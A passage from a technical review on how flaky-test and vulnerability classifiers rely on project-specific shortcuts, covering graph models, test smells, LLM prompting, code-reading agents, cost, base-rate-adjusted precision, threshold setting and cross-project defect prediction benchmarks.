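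For flaky tests, *NeuroFlake* may overstate the benefit of data flow when it compares GraphCodeBERT, which uses data flow, with CodeBERT. On unseen projects, GraphCodeBERT had an average F1 of 0.614 over six categories of test, and CodeBERT had 0.207. But only GraphCodeBERT was adjusted for rare categories, and CodeBERT scored zero in four of the five flaky categories. FlakyLens, a better-trained classifier also based on CodeBERT, scored 0.658. NeuroFlake exceeded that score only by supplementing GraphCodeBERT with tokens that occur in at least three training projects.

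#### Shortcuts in the graph

Graph models can have shortcuts of their own. Das and colleagues tested two, DeepWukong and ReVeal, that replace programmers' names with labels such as `VAR1`. The researchers added this line to the start of every function:

```c
if (0 == 1) return;
```

The condition is never true, so the line doesn't affect what the program does. Yet DeepWukong's recall fell by 29 percentage points and ReVeal's by 21. Das and colleagues trace this to the training data, a collection of C and C++ programs called SARD. In 326 of its files, the repair added an impossible condition such as `if(5!=5)`, so the networks could have learned to associate such conditions with repaired code. For comparison, renaming identifiers lowered the precision of LineVul, which does read names, by 68 points.

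The extra line hardly affected DeepDFA's predictions, because the line sets no variable. That stability is useful only if relevant changes do alter the predictions, but the predictions never changed when Das and colleagues corrected programs that had reserved too little memory.

### Test smells in place of words

Another way to avoid names is to describe each test by its design. A test smell is a pattern of poor test design, such as a fixed wait ("Sleepy Test") or several assertions in one test ("Assertion Roulette"). In *On the use of test smells for prediction of flaky tests*, Camara, Endo and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers on 19 smells, the number of smells and the number of lines, using the data from the original vocabulary study.

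On a random split, words did much better. The random forest had an F1 of 0.97 with words and 0.83 with smells. The researchers then applied the trained classifiers to flaky tests from iDFlakies, 35 from projects in the training data and 120 from others. The table shows recall for four of their eight classifiers:

| Classifier | Same projects, smells | Same projects, words | Other projects, smells | Other projects, words |
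|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Support vector machine | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| Logistic regression | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.56 |

The eight classifiers' average recall on other projects was 0.46 with smells and 0.30 with words. The highest recall from a single classifier was almost the same for both, at 0.55 with smells and 0.56 with words.

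Camara and colleagues conclude that smells work better than words across projects. But as in their replication of the vocabulary study, the test data contain no stable tests, so the smell-based classifiers may just flag more tests of every kind. On the random split, the smell-based forest wrongly flagged about 17% of stable tests, and the word-based one about 3%. If those rates carried over to new projects in which 2.4% of tests are flaky, the smell-based forest would have a precision of 0.07 and an F1 of 0.13, and the word-based one would have 0.19 and 0.23. But the false alarm rates might well change on new projects.

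The most informative feature was the number of lines, which isn't a test smell. Its information gain was 0.25, three times that of the next feature, Assertion Roulette. Pinto and colleagues had matched flaky and stable tests by length, but Camara and colleagues drew their stable tests at random, so the classifiers could use length as a clue. The smell Sleepy Test has a clearer connection to flakiness, and 105 of the 112 tests with it were flaky. But those 105 are only 8% of the flaky tests, so a rule based on this smell would miss the rest.

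The approach also works only when the program that detects smells can find the code that a test exercises. It often couldn't, and only 155 of the 422 flaky tests from iDFlakies remained after this step.

### Larger language models

Larger models might be expected to rely less on names, but an experiment from 2023 found the opposite in some model families. Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, swapped two of Python's built-in functions and asked language models to continue the code:

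```python
len, print = print, len
def print_len(x):
    "Print the length of x"
```

After the first line, `print` measures length and `len` prints, so the correct continuation is `len(print(x))`. The researchers built 1,000 such examples from real functions and compared the probabilities each model gave to the correct code and the original code. Every model gave the original, incorrect code a higher probability in every example. The gap generally widened with model size in the OPT, GPT-3 and InstructGPT families, but changed little with size in the CodeGen models, which were trained on code.

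Miceli-Barone and colleagues also asked chat models to choose between the two versions, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Anthropic's models chose correctly 10% to 18% of the time, and OpenAI's, including GPT-4, less than 4%. These models are long out of date. The test is also much harsher than working with ordinary code, where `len` almost always has its usual meaning. It shows how strongly those models relied on familiar meanings, but not whether a classifier would mistake a product name for a sign of flakiness.

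*LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025), whose title states its conclusion, extends the idea with a test in which the model receives the complete rules of a small language. In one version, `+` subtracts and `<` means "greater than". In another, the operators are replaced by unfamiliar symbols, which have no usual meaning to mislead the model. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) uses both versions for a task closer to classification, predicting whether a program will run or break one of the rules. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) also reported that misleading names lowered performance in the Face/Off experiments described earlier, in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*.

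#### Asking a language model whether a test is flaky

A general language model has no training on a particular flaky-test data set, so it can't have learned that data set's project names as shortcuts in the usual way. Berndt and colleagues tried GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-120b and Qwen3-Coder-480b without any further training. They used a bare question, a question with instructions to reason about possible problems, and a version that added six worked examples. The best MCC on each data set came from GPT-OSS-120b:

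| | IDoFT | FlakeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tests that are flaky | 85% | 3% |
| Best prompt | Worked examples | Bare question |
| MCC | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Precision | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| Recall | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| F1 | 0.82 | 0.17 |
| F1, flag everything | 0.92 | 0.06 |

On IDoFT, no combination of model and prompt had a higher F1 than flagging every test as flaky. On FlakeBench, GPT-OSS-120b would have flagged about 1,500 of the 8,574 tests, including about 150 of the 280 flaky ones. That is three times better than picking tests at random, but nine out of ten warnings would be false.

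The answers also varied between identical runs, although the researchers used a setting meant to make the output repeatable. With the best prompt on IDoFT, GPT-OSS-120b gave a different answer for about 13% of tests from one run to the next, while its MCC hardly changed. Developers at SAP told the researchers that people quickly lose trust in a tool that gives different answers to the same question.

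Much stronger models existed by late 2026, so 0.27 and 0.17 aren't estimates of what a current model would score. But even a better model can't read code that isn't in the prompt, and the reviewers in the same study often thought the test's code didn't reveal the problem.

The FlakeBench result is a reason to re-examine the high scores of trained classifiers. Gültekin and colleagues' CodeBERT had an F1 of 0.984 on FlakeBench projects it hadn't trained on. CodeBERT is far smaller than GPT-OSS-120b, so its advantage must come from training on the data set. It may have learned real patterns of flakiness that the larger model missed, or a difference in how the flaky and stable tests were collected. Such a difference would be the same in every project, so a cross-project split wouldn't remove it. Testing the trained CodeBERT on flaky and stable tests from a separate set of reruns would help distinguish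 these explanations.

### Reading more code and running it

A model with access to the whole codebase has to guess less. A classifier that sees only the text of the Orion test can only estimate whether half a second is long enough for the job to finish. An agent (a language model that can use tools such as a file search or a terminal) can open `submitJob` and check whether it returns before the job is done. If it does, the test depends on timing, even if the function has a meaningless name.

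The agent can also run the test repeatedly. One pass and one failure settle the question. If the test fails in 1% of runs, it takes about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure. An agent that has read the code could deliberately slow down Orion's server. If this raises the failure rate to 20%, 14 runs are enough.

An agent could test for vulnerabilities in a similar way. For the TensorFlow function that crashes if `num_splits` is zero, it could search for the callers, write an input that should pass a zero through them, and run the code on it. A crash would confirm the flaw. A run without a crash would be weaker evidence that the function is safe, because the agent may have missed another route to it.

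Even a little information from running the code can help. Camara and colleagues describe FlakeFlagger's classifier, which combines test smells with measurements such as which lines a test covers. Its recall was about the same as a vocabulary-based classifier's (74% versus 72%), but its precision was 49 points higher.

Giving a model more code to read does not always help. Berndt and colleagues found in informal trials that adding the relevant code could improve a model's answers, but a person or a tool has to select that code. Wang and Huang cite research in which code from other functions made vulnerability detection worse unless the model had been trained to reason about that code. In *More Context, Mixed Results*, letting an agent look through the code worked better than a fixed selection of nearby code for spotting scrambled names, but not for replacing them.

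#### Agents for finding vulnerabilities

Wang and Huang describe QLCoder, an agent that writes search queries for CodeQL, a tool that finds patterns in a codebase. The agent starts from the public description of a known vulnerability and its repair, runs each query on the vulnerable and repaired versions of the project, and uses the results to improve the query. QLCoder succeeded for 53.4% of the vulnerabilities in a Java benchmark, with an F1 of 0.70. A team can read such a query and run it on other code, but most of these projects have to compile first.

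Wang and Huang's system, Phoenix, uses three language-model agents on PrimeVul's pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions. The first extracts the relevant lines from both versions. The second compares them, reads the description of the vulnerability and writes the requirement that only the repaired version meets. The third receives one version at a time and decides whether it meets the requirement.

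| What the third agent receives | F1 | Both versions judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant lines only | 0.51 | 19.9% |
| Relevant lines and the requirement | 0.825 | 64.4% |
| Flag everything | 0.67 | 0% |
| Toss a coin for each version | 0.50 | 25% |

The last two rows are calculated from the design of the test, in which half the functions are vulnerable. Without the requirement, Phoenix did about as well as tossing a coin. The best earlier system that Wang and Huang cite had an F1 of 0.668, about the same as flagging every function, and judged both versions correctly in 21.4% of pairs.

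The requirement therefore accounts for nearly all of the improvement, but the second agent wrote it after seeing the repair, which wouldn't exist for an undiscovered flaw. Wang and Huang reply that the third agent never sees the two versions together, and that in practice the requirement could come from existing tests, security policies or an expert. That would make Phoenix useful for checking code against a known rule, but the score of 0.825 doesn't show how well it would find unknown flaws.

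Some of Phoenix's mistakes also show why running code can be better than reading it. In one PHP function, the third agent accepted the loop condition `u >= 0` as a proper check, but `u` is unsigned, so the condition is always true. Running the loop with a suitable input would expose the problem.

These results don't establish that agents beat classifiers on an unfamiliar codebase, because QLCoder and Phoenix start from a known vulnerability and its repair, which a classifier doesn't receive. A fair comparison would give an agent and a classifier the same unseen repositories and the same budget, including the time spent checking their warnings, and count the flaws each one finds that someone could confirm.

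### Cost per item

The remaining case for a word-based classifier is that it needs little computation. It only looks up the tokens and combines their weights, which usually takes well under a millisecond on an ordinary processor. The DeepDFA paper reports the measured time per function for its own model and two text models. The last column scales those times to 100,000 functions.

| Model and hardware | Time per function | 100,000 functions |
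|---|---|---|
| DeepDFA, ordinary processor | 5.8 ms | 10 minutes |
| UniXcoder, ordinary processor | 486 ms | 13.5 hours |
| LineVul, ordinary processor | 1,068 ms | 30 hours |
| UniXcoder, graphics processor | 9.5 ms | 16 minutes |

DeepDFA trained in 9 minutes, while each text model took more than 10 hours. But DeepDFA's training time excludes the work of turning code into graphs, which can be substantial. To prepare the data for VulGNN, a model with only 1.1 million parameters, Farmer and colleagues used 6 to 13 servers with 128 processor cores each. A team that already turns its code into graphs for other analysis could reuse them.

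An agent costs more because it reads more and may run code. If it reads 50,000 tokens for each function at an assumed price of $1 per million, 100,000 functions cost $5,000, not counting tests or builds. Rerunning tests also takes a lot of computing time. If a codebase has 10,000 tests that take ten seconds each, running them all 100 times takes about 2,800 hours.

A fast classifier could choose which tests to rerun first. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 tests are flaky and the classifier's top 1,000 contain 80 of them. Rerunning only those 1,000 takes 278 hours. Assuming the reruns expose every flaky test, that is 3.5 hours per flaky test found, compared with 14 hours when rerunning everything. But if the classifier learned only names used in its training projects, its ranking on a new codebase may be no better than random. The top 1,000 would then contain about 20 flaky tests, and finding each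 one would take 14 hours, the same as when rerunning everything.

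## Using the classifier on a new codebase

A classifier saves reruns only if it ranks tests accurately on the team's own code. The team can first work out what the published scores would mean at a realistic base rate, then check the ranking by labelling some of its own tests.

### Convert the published precision

Pinto and colleagues' random forest had a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.91 on data in which half the tests were flaky. With 1,000 flaky and 1,000 stable tests, it would flag 910 of the flaky ones. At 99% precision, it would also flag about 9 stable ones (910 × 0.01 / 0.99 ≈ 9.2), a false alarm rate of about 0.9%.

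In all the data that Pinto and colleagues collected, before balancing, 2.2% of tests were flaky. A codebase with 10,000 tests and the same base rate has 220 flaky tests and 9,780 stable ones:

Flaky tests flagged = 220 × 0.91 = 200

Stable tests flagged = 9,780 × 0.0092 = 90

Precision = 200 / (200 + 90) = 0.69

For any base rate p, recall r and false alarm rate f, the formula is

precision = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

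The same forest would give these results for 10,000 tests:

| Base rate | Tests flagged | Flaky tests among them | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,596 | 4,550 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 993 | 910 | 0.92 |
| 2.2% | 290 | 200 | 0.69 |
| 0.4% | 128 | 36 | 0.28 |
| 0.14% | 105 | 13 | 0.12 |

The last row may be the most realistic for those projects, because reruns of the new versions found only 86 flaky tests among about 63,000, or 0.14%. The 2.2% figure combines flaky tests from old versions with stable tests from new ones. Medeiros and colleagues report a precision of 0.041 for their Swift classifier at its natural base rate of 0.4%, so about one warning in 24 would be right.

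The precision of 0.69 is also uncertain. The forest's test data included only about 280 stable tests, so a false alarm rate of 0.9% means about three false alarms. A 95% confidence interval for that rate is 0.2% to 3.1%, which gives a precision between 0.40 and 0.90. The calculation also assumes that the classifier works as well on the new code as on the old. If its recall halved and its false alarm rate doubled, the precision would be 0.36.

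Users can check the forest without labels by counting how many tests it flags. If 2.2% of tests are flaky, it should flag about 2.9%. If it flags 30% of the tests in a new codebase, its false alarm rate has almost certainly risen, because it is unlikely that so many tests are flaky.

### Label a random local sample

The team should draw the sample at random from the whole codebase. A sample of tests that developers have complained about would overstate the base rate, and those tests may be easier or harder to classify than the rest.

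The number of flaky tests in the sample, not its total size, determines how precisely the team can measure recall. The intervals below assume that the classifier finds 80% of the flaky tests in the sample:

| Flaky tests in the sample | Tests to label at a 2.2% base rate | At a 0.4% base rate | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 455 | 2,500 | 0.49–0.94 |
| 20 | 909 | 5,000 | 0.58–0.92 |
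| 50 | 2,273 | 12,500 | 0.67–0.89 |
| 100 | 4,545 | 25,000 | 0.71–0.87 |

Fifty flaky tests are a reasonable target, but finding them can take a lot of computing time. If each test takes ten seconds and the team runs it 100 times, labelling 2,273 tests takes about 630 hours.

Sampling flagged and unflagged tests separately gives a better estimate of precision, with less work, than a simple random sample of all tests. Suppose the classifier flags 300 of 10,000 tests. The team reruns 100 of the flagged tests and finds that 60 are flaky, so the estimated precision is 0.60, with an interval from 0.50 to 0.69. A simple random sample of 700 tests would contain only about 21 flagged ones, which would widen the interval to about 0.39 to 0.78.

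The team then reruns 600 of the 9,700 unflagged tests and finds three flaky ones. That suggests about 49 missed flaky tests, compared with about 180 among the flagged tests, so recall is about 0.79. Because this estimate is based on only three flaky tests, the true count of missed tests could be anywhere from about 16 to 142, and recall anywhere from 0.56 to 0.92, even if the 180 were exact. Measuring recall takes more reruns than measuring precision because most of the flaky tests that a classifier misses are scattered among thousands of stable ones.

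If the team labels n tests and finds none flaky, the base rate is probably below 3 / n, which is about 1% for 300 tests.

### Set the threshold

A threshold that worked on balanced training data will usually be wrong for a new codebase. If a classifier trained on balanced data gives a test a 90% chance of being flaky, the odds are 9 to 1. If the base rate in the new codebase is 2.2%, multiplying these odds by 0.022 / 0.978 gives corrected odds of 0.20, or a 17% chance. This correction assumes that the original probability was accurate and that only the base rate has changed.

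The right threshold depends on how much worse it is to miss a flaky test than to check a stable one. If it is 15 times as bad, the best choice is to flag any test whose chance of being flaky is above 1/16, or about 6%. A team that can check only 100 tests a week can skip this calculation and check the 100 with the highest scores.

Chiu recommends choosing the threshold on held-out data from the target project, because F1 at a fixed threshold can change sharply when a classifier moves to a new project. But a new threshold can't improve a ranking that is barely better than chance, as Chiu's was on QEMU.

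Small samples also make the threshold uncertain. Suppose the sample contains 20 flaky tests and the team sets the threshold at the sixteenth-highest score among them, aiming for 80% recall. Recall on the rest of the codebase could be anywhere from 56% to 91%. The team should measure final performance on labelled tests that it didn't use to choose the threshold.

### Compare it with a rule and a local model

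The team can use the same labelled sample to check whether the downloaded classifier is worth using, by comparing it with simpler baselines. One is a trivial rule, such as flagging every test that contains `sleep`. Another is a small model trained only on the local labels, such as a logistic regression on word counts. The team can score this model by cross-validation, keeping all tests from the same class in one fold. Training takes very little time once the labels exist. Chiu's combined model took about 12 seconds to train on 9,769 functions on a laptop.

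Each method should flag the same number of tests, so that the comparison depends on how the methods rank the tests and not on their thresholds. If the downloaded classifier then finds 30 of 50 flaky tests and the local model finds 27, the difference could easily be due to chance. In that case the local model is the safer choice, because the team knows where its labels came from and can retrain it as the code changes.

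*Cross-Project Bug Localization* (Rao and Chimalakonda, 2026) provides some direct evidence on whether outside data help a team that has few labels of its own. Rao and Chimalakonda trained three models to rank a project's files by how likely they are to contain the fault described in a bug report. They trained each model on about 20% of a project's labelled bugs, then on the same bugs plus those of another project, for 63 pairs drawn from 13 Python projects. The smallest project had only 122 labelled bugs, which left 24 for training.

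Outside data clearly helped one model, TRANP-CNN, which did better with them in 81% of project pairs and worse in 9.5%. BLAZE did better in 60% and worse in 30%, but its average gain was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for pairs that shared a target project. The third model, COOBA, uses gradient reversal to remove differences between projects. It also did worse in 30% of pairs, and its small average gain was no longer statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests, so gradient reversal didn't reliably prevent harm here either.

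Any two of the models agreed on whether outside data helped for only 44% to 54% of project pairs. So if outside data helps one model, that is weak evidence that it will help another, even on the same two projects. The models ranked files, which is a different task from classifying tests. Every model also had some local labels, so the comparison doesn't show how a downloaded classifier would do without any.

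### What research on defect prediction found

Researchers have studied transfer between projects longest in defect prediction, the task of predicting which files or components of a program contain bugs. Most of their models used code metrics, such as length, complexity and the number of recent changes, instead of names, so the results are only indirect evidence about word-based classifiers.

In *Cross-project defect prediction* (2009), Zimmermann and four colleagues took 12 systems, including Firefox, Internet Explorer and the Windows kernel, and tested 622 combinations in which a model trained on one system predicted defects in another. They counted a combination as a success if precision, recall and accuracy were all above 0.75. Only 21 combinations (3.4%) succeeded.

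Models did not always transfer well between similar projects. Firefox and Internet Explorer are both web browsers written in C and C++. A model trained on Firefox predicted defects in Internet Explorer with a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.88, but a model trained on Internet Explorer predicted defects in Firefox with a precision of 0.54 and a recall of 0.04. Across all the combinations, training and testing on systems from the same domain raised accuracy but had no significant effect on precision or recall.

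The success criterion is strict, and it is harder to meet on some projects than on others. At a base rate of 2.2%, the forest from the start of this section would have a precision of 0.69 and fail the criterion, but its warnings would still be useful. Each model was also trained on only one system.

#### Selecting and aligning the training data

Later methods were designed to make the outside data resemble the target project. They needed the target's code but not its labels. Turhan and colleagues, for example, found the ten most similar training examples for each file in the target project and trained only on those.

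Camargo Cruz and Ochimizu took the logarithm of each metric and used medians to put the projects on a common scale. On that scale, a 300-line file counts as ordinary in a project where the typical file has 300 lines, even if the typical file in another project has 100.

A method by Z. He and colleagues comes closest to solving the problem of project-specific names. It trains a model to distinguish each outside project from the target project, keeps the outside projects that are hardest to distinguish from the target, and removes the features that best separate them from it. With a bag of words, such a method would remove "orion", but it could also remove `sleep` if one project used it much more than the other.

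Names are harder to align across projects than metrics. Every project has file lengths, so a program can rescale them, but rescaling can't make the name "oozie" informative in a project where it never occurs.

#### Benchmarks of these methods

*A systematic mapping study on cross-project defect prediction* (2017) reports that other publications had reused only ten of the proposed methods in their own case studies, which is one reason to distrust the individual papers in the field.

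Herbold, Trautsch and Grabowski (2017), in *A Comparative Study to Benchmark Cross-project Defect Prediction Approaches*, reimplemented 24 methods and tested them on five data collections. They included only methods based on software metrics. After a reader noticed an inconsistency, they found a mistake in their statistics and published new rankings in *Correction of "A Comparative Study to Benchmark Cross-project Defect Prediction Approaches"* (2017).

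In the corrected rankings, training on all the outside data without selection or alignment did better than 17 of the methods and worse than only six. Camargo Cruz and Ochimizu's method ranked first. Compared with untreated data, it raised the MCC by 0.01 to 0.10 in four of the five collections and lowered it by 0.07 in the fifth.

Herbold and colleagues also applied the 0.75 criterion from the 2009 study. At least one method met it for only 10 of 86 software products, and nine of those ten had fewer than 100 files or other units to classify. No single method met it for more than four products, and labeling everything defective also met it for four. Models trained and tested within the same product met it for only 13, so moving to a new project wasn't the only problem. The metrics may not contain enough information to reach 0.75 on all three measures.

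*Benchmarking cross-project defect prediction approaches with costs metrics* (Herbold, 2018) compared 26 methods by cost and found that labelling everything defective was better on average. Only one method did significantly better than this rule, and only on one of three cost measures in one of two data sets. The ranking by cost was unrelated to the earlier ranking by measures such as F1 and MCC.

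Much of this result follows from the base rate. One of the cost measures weights a missed defect 15 times as heavily as a false alarm, and 34% of the units in the larger data set are defective. Even a classifier with no false alarms would have to find 87% of the defective units to do better than flagging everything. For flaky tests, with a base rate of 2.2%, flagging everything has about three times the cost of flagging nothing, so a classifier has much more room to help.

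Module size is a strong baseline. *How Far We Have Progressed in the Journey?* (2018) compares published defect prediction methods with two rules that rank a project's modules by size, one largest first and the other smallest first. These rules need no training data, yet they performed as well as or better than most of the published methods. A team with a new codebase can try both in a few minutes.

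### What to report

Authors can give readers most of what they need to judge a classifier in one or two tables, and reviewers can ask for whatever is missing:

- The number of projects in the training, validation and test data for each split, with a note of any projects that are closely related.
- The number of examples and the base rate for each project, before and after any balancing. With these, a reader can calculate how well a rule based only on the project's name would score.
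- The scores of trivial baselines on the same test data, including one that gives every example the same label and one that uses only length.
- Scores for each project, preferably with all four cells of the confusion matrix, so that readers can recalculate precision for their own base rate. An average can conceal how common a failure is. On FlakeFlagger, Gültekin and colleagues found that flagging every test gave a higher F1 than the classifier in 19 of 23 projects.
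- The score on unseen projects beside the random-split score, in the same table and at the natural base rate.
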